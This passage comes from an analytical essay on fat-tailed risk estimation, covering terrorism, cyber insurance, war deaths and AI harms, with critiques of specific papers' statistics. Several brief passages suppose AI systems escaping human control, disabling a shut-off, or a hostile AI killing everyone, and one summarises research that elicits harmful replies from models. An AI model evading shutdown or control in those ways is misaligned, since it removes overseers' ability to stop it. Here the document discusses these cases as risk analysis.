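In the middle scenario, the expected number of such attacks is about three times as high under the power law as under the log-normal. Under every model, the expected number is 25 times as high in the highest scenario as in the lowest. Uncertainty about how often attacks occur therefore matters more than uncertainty about the tail, as Mohler observes. He narrowed the range with a model in which the rate of attacks fluctuates but tends to return to a long-term level. Most of the probability in that model falls between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths over the decade. The middle scenario implies about 1,650.

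A single decade is too short to test these forecasts well. In the middle scenario, the chance of a decade without a 9/11-sized attack is 54 per cent under the power law and 81 per cent under the log-normal, so such a decade would be unsurprising under either.

Gill (2013) doubts that one distribution can describe 40 years of terrorism. Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined as groups such as the Provisional IRA disappeared, while Chechen attacks began after the Soviet Union collapsed. The record also omits plots that governments stopped or attackers abandoned. Clauset and Woodard accept that their figures depend on past prevention efforts, so the risk could change if those efforts do.

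White (2013) uses American presidents to illustrate the danger of extrapolating from a short record. No president had been assassinated before 1865, so a forecaster relying on the record in 1864 would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who projected that rate forward would have expected five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

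Attacks also come in clusters. Schoenberg compares them to earthquakes and their aftershocks, and White cites models in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. Even if clustering doesn't change the expected number of large attacks, it changes the chance of at least one. In the simple calculation above, the expected number over 40 years was 0.38. If 9/11-sized attacks always came in pairs, the expected number of pairs would be 0.19, and the chance of any such attack would be 17 per cent instead of 32 per cent. Clustering also probably makes the intervals too narrow.

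Clauset and Woodard reply that their method does not require independence and that a more detailed model could include correlations between attacks. They had already written that it would be foolish to expect the assumption to hold over very long periods. Schoenberg adds that forecasting human behaviour is difficult because people may respond to the forecast. If governments improve security in response to a high estimate, the estimate may turn out to be too high.

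### A cyber loss 100 times the largest

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) extrapolate much further from a shorter record. They used a language model to search cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that affected at least two organisations, and found more than 150, with over 5,000 claims in total. They checked 300 of these claims by hand and found four errors.

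Four of the events caused economic losses of about a billion dollars or more. The largest by number of victims was the breach of MOVEit, a program for transferring files. Insurance policies have deductibles and limits, so claims do not show full economic losses. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured each event by its number of victims, and gave more weight to victims from years for which they had fewer claims.

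The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.52 and a density exponent of 1.74, which makes the tail index 0.74. Events ten times as large are therefore about 5.5 times rarer. The paper's formula mistakenly uses the density exponent, but the result is correct for the tail index. In 10,000 bootstrap samples, the log-normal fitted slightly better on average, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. They calculated a return period from each sample and averaged the results.

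| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 27.8 years | 40.2 years |
| 100 | 205.9 years | 621.0 years |
| 250 | 474.1 years | 1,904.4 years |
| 1,000 | 906.1 years | 4,486.4 years |

They value a MOVEit-sized event at $2 billion and conclude that a loss of $200 billion or more would occur about once every 206 years. They think the insurance industry could manage this, since five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost over $100 billion.

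The standard deviation for that event is three times the average, so 206 years is a poor summary. Because return periods cannot be negative, a spread this large means a minority of samples gave extremely long ones, which account for most of the average. Suppose 95 per cent of samples gave 63 years and 5 per cent gave 2,900. The average return period would be about 205 years and the standard deviation about 620, close to the published figures. But the average annual frequency would be 0.95/63 + 0.05/2,900, or about 0.015, which corresponds to one event in 66 years.

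The real samples will not have split so neatly, but the error always runs in the same direction. The average of several return periods is at least as long as the return period calculated from the average frequency, and the two are equal only if all the samples agree. An insurer's expected cost depends on the frequency, so averaging return periods makes the risk look smaller. This effect grows as the index becomes more uncertain. Analysts who average probabilities find the opposite effect. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) notes that allowing for uncertainty about the parameters tends to raise the estimated probability of extreme events.

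The last row of the table also looks wrong. Under each fitted power law, the return period grows by a fixed factor for each tenfold increase in size, and the samples with the steepest tails increasingly dominate the average. The average must therefore grow at least as fast per tenfold increase beyond 250 times MOVEit as it did between 100 and 250. If all the rows come from the same samples, the return period for 1,000 times MOVEit should be at least about 1,700 years, but the table gives 906.

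An index of 0.74 also implies an infinite mean loss unless losses are capped. Under Henderson and colleagues' valuation, events at least as large as MOVEit cost an average of about $20 billion if losses are capped at $200 billion, and about $41 billion if the cap is $2 trillion. Their comparison with natural disasters is about how often a loss of one particular size occurs, so it doesn't establish how much insurance against larger losses should cost.

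Using victim counts to estimate losses adds another uncertainty. If losses grow in proportion to the number of victims raised to the power c, the tail index for losses is 0.74/c. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, which suggests that c might be below 1. With c = 0.8, the index would be 0.93, and a loss 100 times as large would be about 70 times rarer, compared with 30 times rarer if c = 1. If c were above 1, for example because widespread failures also disrupted the firms that repair them, losses would have a heavier tail than victim counts. The four largest losses do not closely match the number of victims. CrowdStrike had the highest estimated loss, $1.7 billion, but ranked third by weighted victims, and CDK Global ranked seventh.

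Henderson and colleagues compared their forecast with a separate list of cyber catastrophes. The list puts MOVEit's loss at $1 billion and includes nine events between 1998 and 2026 that were at least ten times as large. Their model gives an average return period of 28 years for such events, so it predicts about one in that period. They explain that most of the losses on the list occurred before 2005 and that victim counts are an imperfect substitute for money. When they use CrowdStrike's loss as the baseline instead of MOVEit's, only one event since 2005 is ten times as large.

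Their explanation may be correct, but it means that the frequency of large losses changed greatly within three decades. A forecast for the next two centuries based on five years of claims assumes that no similar change will occur. Such a change could also reduce large losses. Henderson and colleagues mention that some companies shut down their computers when they heard about the NotPetya attack, and responses like this could limit the largest events.

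The power law is a worst case only for the shape of the tail. It predicts more very large events than the two alternatives the paper tested, but the paper combined it with average return periods and present conditions. A worst case for the parameters would use a low index from the bootstrap. At an index of 0.6, for example, an event 100 times as large as MOVEit would be only 16 times rarer.

### From terrorist attacks to human extinction

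The same formula gives a return period for an event of any size. A post on an internet forum extends the power law for terrorist attacks to the death of everyone on Earth, an event almost three million times as deadly as 9/11, and obtains a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. The post rejects this figure as uninformative because power laws often break down beyond some size and new technology could change what terrorists can do.

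Even under a pure power law, the figure varies widely with its inputs. With a threshold of ten deaths and an index of 1.4, the probability is about 0.4 in a billion at the average rate of attacks in 1968–2007 and about 3 in a billion at the 2007 rate. Changing the index by 0.1 multiplies or divides either result by almost eight, whereas the same change altered the return period of a 9/11-sized attack by a factor of only 1.75. Under a log-normal, the probability could be smaller by many orders of magnitude.

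*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* contains a comparable calculation, labelled a "naive power law extrapolation". It uses a tail index of 0.5, taken from earlier research on biological and chemical terrorism, and applies the power law from one death upward. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 14 in a million. If there is one attack a year, and a disaster of that size has a one-in-ten chance of leading to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 in a million, or about 70 in a million over 50 years.

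That is more than 20,000 times the forum post's figure. The two calculations concern different weapons, and a biological weapon could plausibly have a heavier tail because a disease can spread. But most of the gap comes from the difference between an index of 0.5 and one of 1.4, and both calculations extrapolate to outcomes more than a million times larger than any terrorist attack on record.

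## Judging claims that AI harms have fat or thin tails

Nobody appears to have fitted a tail to AI harms measured in deaths or money, and the incident databases are too uneven to support a fit. People who call the tail fat or thin therefore argue from other evidence, such as a few known cases, theoretical models, records of other harms, or the absence of a catastrophe so far.

### Larger losses and heavier tails

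Trout and colleagues argue that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed. They also estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 per cent from 2023 to 2025, as incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. They warn that the data are noisy and that their index mixes very different kinds of event.

Trout and colleagues then argue that the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false statements from Google's AI search feature, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that some lawsuits over deaths could settle for similar amounts. They add that AI systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per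 cent of deployments.

A growing maximum is weak evidence of a heavier tail, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents. By Trout and colleagues' figures, incidents roughly quadrupled in two years. If the tail index α stays the same, the typical largest loss then grows by a factor of 4^(1/α), which is 2.7 if α is 1.4 and 7.2 if α is 0.7. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is much larger than that, but Trout and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not claim that each was the largest loss of its year.

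Losses can also grow without any change in the tail index α. If every loss became ten times as large, α would stay the same, but losses above a fixed amount would become 10^α times as frequent. The tail becomes heavier when the largest losses grow relative to ordinary ones. Three or four court cases are too few to distinguish these changes.

Their point about concentration is stronger because it explains how many losses could occur together. It supports their conclusion that the tail could become heavy if nobody controls it, but it doesn't show that the tail is heavy now or that it follows a power law.

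### A model of threshold crossings

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a fat tail from theory. The model has a control parameter, c, which might stand for computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks on the system. While c is below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. But c fluctuates at random, and when it rises above that value, the system moves to a new state and causes a loss Y.

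Let d be the distance by which c exceeds the critical value. Perrier allows two relationships between d and the loss, and they lead to different tails. In one, the new state is more extreme the closer the system is to the critical value, so that Y = d^(−q) for some positive q. A loss above y then requires d to be smaller than y^(−1/q). If f is the probability density of c at the critical value,

P(Y ≥ y) ≈ f · y^(−1/q),

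which is a power law with index 1/q. The fat tail appears even if c itself follows a bell curve. But it depends on the assumption that losses grow without limit as the system approaches the critical value from above. A system that had barely crossed would then do far more damage than one that had gone well past, and Perrier gives no reason to expect this of AI.

In the other relationship, losses grow with distance, so that Y = d^q and

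P(Y ≥ y) = P(d ≥ y^(1/q)).

The tail of the losses depends on the tail of d. If d is exponentially distributed with rate λ, the right-hand side is exp(−λ · y^(1/q)), which is thin when q is 1 or less, and heavy but not fat when q is above 1. If d follows a power law with index a, the losses follow one with index a/q. The losses therefore have a fat tail only if the analyst assumes a fat tail for d. Perrier acknowledges that the parameter could have an exponential tail, but then assumes a tail that makes the losses fat-tailed.

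The mathematics also has gaps. Perrier's formula for the first relationship uses the chance that c is more than a small distance from the critical value, but the largest losses occur when c is within that distance. As written, the formula gives a fixed positive chance of exceeding any loss, however large. The worked example, with potential x³ − cx, has a stable state at √(c/3) when c is positive and none when c is negative, so there is no safe state below the critical value. There is also no sudden jump above it, because the stable state starts at zero and moves away gradually.

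The paper contains no data and does not identify a control parameter that anyone has measured. It can show at most that a fat tail is possible under some assumptions, since the same framework gives a thin tail under others.

### Exponents borrowed from other harms

Another argument for a fat tail draws on wars, epidemics and cyber losses. Each involves a process that can escalate or spread, as AI harms might, and published fits to each give an index below 1. The analogy is a reason to take a fat tail seriously, but it is a poor source for the index itself, because the fits discussed earlier range from 0.34 for epidemics to 1.4 for terrorist attacks. At 0.34, about one tail event in 10 is at least 1,000 times the threshold, compared with about one in 16,000 at 1.4, so an estimate that borrows its index depends mostly on which comparison is chosen.

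An exponent estimated from another kind of harm applies to an AI harm only if a similar process produces both and their severities are on a similar scale. Cyber losses are the closest match for harms from AI agents that break into computers, since both depend on how many organisations run the same software. They are a poor match for harms from a chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself, because each event usually has a single victim unless the analyst groups all the cases involving one model. Different kinds of AI harm probably have different tails, and the kind with the heaviest tail will account for most of the very large events even if it accounts for few of the incidents overall.

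### What a mild record is worth

The simplest argument for reassurance is that AI has been in wide use for years without causing a catastrophe. How much this proves depends on how likely such a record would be if the tail were fat. Under a power law, the chance that k tail events include none above m times the threshold is

(1 − m^(−α))^k.

If a harm's tail follows a power law with an index of 1, each tail event has a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold. The chance that none of fifty tail events does so is 0.999^50, or 95 per cent, so even a fat-tailed harm would nearly always produce a record with no event that large.

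| Tail index | Chance that 50 tail events include none above 1,000 times the threshold | Tail events at which that chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 93 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 376 |
| 1.0 | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 1.4 | 99.7% | about 47,000 |

Suppose an observer initially considers a power-law tail with an index of 1 and a thin tail equally likely. An event of that size is practically impossible under a thin tail. Learning that none has occurred should still raise the observer's confidence in the thin tail only from 50 to 51 per cent. At the 5 per cent level, the absence of such an event rules out only indices below about 0.41.

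A mild record can be informative if none of its events is much larger than the threshold. With an index of 1, the largest of fifty tail events is typically about 70 times the threshold, and the chance that none exceeds ten times the threshold is only 0.5%. A complete record of fifty events that all fell below that level would therefore be good evidence against such a heavy tail. Knowing only that no catastrophe occurred would not be enough, because this test needs the measured size of each event, which the AI databases mostly lack.

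The record also covers only past systems. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. A count of incidents covers only the first group. If new systems can do things that older ones could not, some of their failures will come from the other two groups, and fitting the old record more carefully will not reveal them.

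### War exponents and the charge of incoherence

A more elaborate argument for reassurance starts from the record of past wars. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) continued a series of analyses that had fitted 111 types of distribution to past deaths in wars and terrorist attacks and found extremely low annual probabilities of human extinction. One of Grilo's estimates for war was about 6 in 100 trillion a year. By contrast, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's power law for wars gives a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war kills eight billion people. At one war every two years, the annual probability is more than two billion times Grilo's. The two analyses measure deaths differently, but most of a gap this wide comes from the choice of curve used to extrapolate beyond the data.

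A critic on the forum where the series appeared objected that someone could use the same method to "prove" AI harmless. The critic reasoned that AI is a kind of machine, and that past deaths from machines, such as cars and factory equipment, are a tiny share of the world population. Grilo agreed that an astronomically low figure for extinction by AI would not make sense, and said he would assess AI separately from war.

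He nevertheless later used a war exponent to challenge another forum user's estimate of AI risk. The user had offered rough figures of a 20 per cent chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30 per cent chance that AI causes extinction. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. He then took a tail index of 1.60 for battle deaths, which makes an event ten times as deadly 10^(−1.60), or 2.5 per cent, as likely. If AI catastrophes follow the same law, the chance of one that kills at least a tenth of humanity is

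0.06 / 0.0251 = 2.39,

or 239 per cent. Since no probability can exceed 100 per cent, Grilo concluded that the estimate of extinction was far too high.

The arithmetic is valid, so the 6 per cent estimate, the power law and the index of 1.60 cannot all be right. The index is probably the mistake. The published tail indices for war deaths compared earlier are all below 1, so 1.60 looks like a density exponent used as a tail index. Converted to a tail index, it becomes 0.60, which implies a 24 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity. Many people would find that figure too high, but it is coherent, because the contradiction arises only for indices above 1.22.

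Grilo has a further argument that could restore it. He expects real tails to fall faster than a power law for the largest events, because no event can kill more people than are alive. If such a cut-off made extinction more than about four times rarer than the pure power law implies, the 6 per cent estimate would again require an impossible chance of a smaller disaster. The argument depends on AI catastrophes having the same kind of cut-off as wars.

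The other user rejected the power law. He thought a superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or nobody, and he put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity at around one in a thousand. Those beliefs are consistent, since nearly all the probability of losing at least a tenth of humanity then comes from extinction. Wars escalate through the decisions of many people, who can stop at any stage, whereas a hostile AI that no longer depended on humans might not stop. But no record supports the all-or-nothing model either, and its 6 per cent estimate comes entirely from judgement.

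He also argued that a small doubt about the power law matters more than its exponent. Grilo puts the ten-year risk of extinction below one in a million. Someone who gave 99 per cent of the weight to Grilo's model and 1 per cent to the all-or-nothing model would get about 600 in a million. As with the combined forecasts for terrorism, the most pessimistic model accounts for most of the result, so the disagreement becomes one about how much weight to give that model rather than about the exponent.

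Historical catastrophes of all kinds give a figure between these extremes. In the record of epidemics since 429 BC, the Black Death and the plague of Justinian each killed more than a quarter of the people alive, by Cirillo and Taleb's estimates. No war in their record killed as large a share. Two such events in about 2,450 years is a rate of 0.8 per cent a decade, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.1 to 3 per cent. Calculating this rate requires no fitted curve, but it assumes that conditions have stayed comparable and that chroniclers missed nothing on that scale. Disasters that kill a large share of humanity are therefore possible but rare. The rate is not an estimate for AI, which caused neither plague, and neither came close to causing human extinction.

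### Rare outputs and large harms

In the study of wars or cyber losses, the tail consists of large harms, but research on language models often uses "tail risk" for something else. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request, so the tail in its title consists of unlikely replies.

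Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt. Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took only its single most predictable reply to each, and at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

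Sampling that heavily is expensive. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 500 samples will contain none 95 per cent of the time. Angell and colleagues therefore alter the model's internal activity so that harmful replies become common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If p(x) is the probability of reply x under the original model, q(x) its probability under the altered one, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

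(1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

For example, if a fifth of the altered model's replies are harmful, and those replies are on average 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's weights and another model to judge what is harmful.

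Researchers can run an AI model thousands of times under identical conditions, or deliberately make harmful replies more frequent. They can't do either with wars, and the record of wars grows by perhaps one event every two years. But these tests measure how often harmful replies occur, not how severe they are. If a million people a day made a request that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, there would be about 100 harmful replies a day. A reply that insults someone and a reply that helps someone build a weapon can each count as one. The estimate therefore helps to determine λ, the number of events per year, but provides no information about the power-law exponent α.

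Even when estimating how often harm occurs, large samples don't remove the problem of unseen cases. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They also had some success predicting the highest such probability among held-out requests. However, they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the evaluation and test sets, so the held-out requests closely resembled those in the evaluation set.

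Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a harder case, a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. An evaluation with a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion uses after release would contain about a hundred. They tested an existing method that scores how close a model comes to failure on each evaluation prompt, fits a line to the highest scores and extends it. On real prompts that users had marked as toxic, the method underestimated the worst score for all eleven models.

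The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, and by a median factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. Engineers can change the system that produces this tail, which is seldom true of natural hazards. However, the language-model scores are probabilities of a bad reply, so their tail could be predictable even if the tail of deaths or losses is not.

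### Precaution under an unknown tail

*The Precautionary Principle*, by Taleb and his co-authors, argues for caution when the evidence cannot show whether the tail is fat, because some harms are irreversible and can spread through a whole system. Repeatedly accepting a small chance of such a harm eventually makes it likely. For example, an annual risk of one in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one occurrence over a thousand years. The paper therefore argues that those who want to take the risk should have to show that it is safe, and that a lack of evidence for harm is not enough.

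Uncertainty about the index gives this argument some mathematical support. Suppose the index is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.8. The average chance that a tail event reaches 1,000 times the threshold is then about 1 in 2,000, eight times the chance at an index of exactly 1.4. The average is higher because the heavier tail raises it far more than the lighter tail lowers it. Greater uncertainty about the index can therefore raise the expected number of disasters, even when the middle estimate stays the same.

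The usual reply is that this argument would count against every new technology, because each one starts with an unknown tail. Nobody had a long record of electrical fires when electricity entered homes. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers responded in 1894 by founding Underwriters Laboratories to test equipment and set standards, so the technology spread while people were still learning its risks. A rule that required proof of safety first might have prevented that spread.

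Precaution can also cause harm, some of it with uncertain tails. Delaying AI could delay medicines or defences against cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will raise US output by up to 5.4 per cent over ten years, and the company Trout works for estimates that about $200 billion of that depends on whether insurers do their part. The second figure is a rough adjustment to someone else's model, but delay would clearly do some harm.

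An infinite expected loss wouldn't show which precaution to choose, because every precaution that reduced it by a fixed share would be worth any finite price. Real losses have a ceiling, so their mean is finite and the argument from an infinite mean fails.

A decision can instead start from the cost of a particular precaution. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $5 trillion. It pays for itself if the annual chance of the disaster is above 0.4 per cent, or once in 250 years. For a 9/11-sized attack, the plausible models gave return periods from 87 to 334 years, a range that includes 250. The tail evidence for AI is much poorer, so it will often be too weak to show whether a precaution is worth its cost.

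Taleb and his co-authors can answer part of the objection, because they limit the principle to harms that are both systemic and irreversible. An AI system that escaped human control could cause such harm, but a chatbot's false promise of a refund does not. Within that limit, not knowing the tail's shape supports strict precautions for a few uses of AI and much less for the rest. It does not show that a given precaution would work, and people who disagree about whether loss of control is possible will also disagree about which uses the principle covers.

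### Rules triggered by incidents

Rules that take effect after an incident avoid some of the drawbacks of acting too early. A government could decide in advance that an AI incident above a certain size will trigger compulsory audits or a pause, and leave developers alone until then. Agreeing on the response beforehand also makes a rushed or weak one less likely.

Some industries have become much safer after accidents. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators formed an institute to inspect one another's plants and pool data on incidents, and Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents have since declined sharply. The anaesthetics profession worked with insurers to study malpractice claims, and partly because of this work, deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Both industries could learn because each accident left nearly everyone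 alive and the technology under control.

If the tail is fat, the event that triggers the rule may be much larger than the trigger. Under a power law, the chance that the first event above the trigger is at least ten times as large as the trigger is 4 per cent at an index of 1.4 and 20 per cent at 0.7. At 0.7, the chance that it is at least a hundred times as large is 4 per cent. If the tail is thin and the trigger is set well above the typical event, an event would almost never reach ten times the trigger.

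One large event is not enough to measure the tail. With fifty events above the trigger, the standard error of the index would be about 14 per cent. If the trigger is 100 times the threshold and the index is 1, collecting those fifty requires about 5,000 events above the threshold. A regulator who waits for this measurement before acting will therefore act only after most of the disasters it was supposed to help prevent have happened.

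Lowering the trigger helps because small events happen sooner and more often. Signs of danger can also trigger a rule before any harm occurs. Carpenter and colleagues mention Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then" commitments, under which a company would shut a model down if it showed dangerous capabilities. The choice of measure also matters. The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, so it would have triggered a rule that counts unauthorised actions, but possibly not one that counts stolen customer records or deaths.

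### Evidence other than counts

Checking which firms rely on the same model can reveal a danger that a claims record misses. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an AI failure. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year, and more than 25 almost never fail in the same year. If all the firms rely on one model and fail together, the average is still ten a year, but all 10,000 fail at once about once in 1,000 years. A fifty-year record would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no such event. An insurer could still find the risk before it causes any claims by asking its customers which model they use, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track this. A real provider's customers would not all fail in the same way, so the insurer would also need to know which ones could switch to another model.

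How fast a failure spreads relative to how long people take to stop it can determine the index. Suppose damage grows as e^(rt), as in the epidemic example, but r is fixed and the containment time t follows an exponential distribution with mean τ. The same calculation then gives a power law for damage, with index 1/(rτ). If damage doubles every day, r is 0.69. The index is then 0.72 when the mean containment time is two days and 1.44 when it is one day, so halving the containment time doubles the index. The power law depends on the assumed distribution of containment times, but companies can measure growth rates and response times in drills and small incidents, long before they have fifty large losses.

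A power law has no maximum, but limits on damage can impose one. An agent that can spend at most $10,000 cannot lose $10 million. Seven hundred such agents can lose $7 million between them, so a limit on each agent does not protect against a failure that affects many agents at once unless the total is also limited. Trout and colleagues suggest "circuit-breakers" for the agent economy as a whole. In the example above, an automatic shut-off that reliably worked within ten days would keep the damage from growing more than about a thousandfold. Engineers would have to test whether the shut-off is that reliable, including when an AI system tries to disable it.

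Better measurement of losses would improve any later fit. Estimates for the same event can differ widely. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions of dollars, while Henderson and colleagues used $1.7 billion. Trout and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a shared database that combines public reports with insurers' private claims. Claims give actual amounts instead of severity grades, though they leave out losses the policy did not cover.

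For disasters that have never happened, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate the expected losses from a car bomb with radioactive caesium, given a particular street corner in Atlanta and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a detailed scenario can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because its writers must explain each step and what might stop it.

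Cost estimates of this kind depend on things people can check, such as the number of buildings or customers exposed. The probabilities are harder to trust. Trout and colleagues say that insurers priced nuclear accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s despite very limited data, but nuclear plants were few, similar and slow to change. Underwriters estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe have no comparable system to study for decades. Comparing their earlier estimates with smaller incidents that occurred would at least show how accurate those estimates are at that scale.
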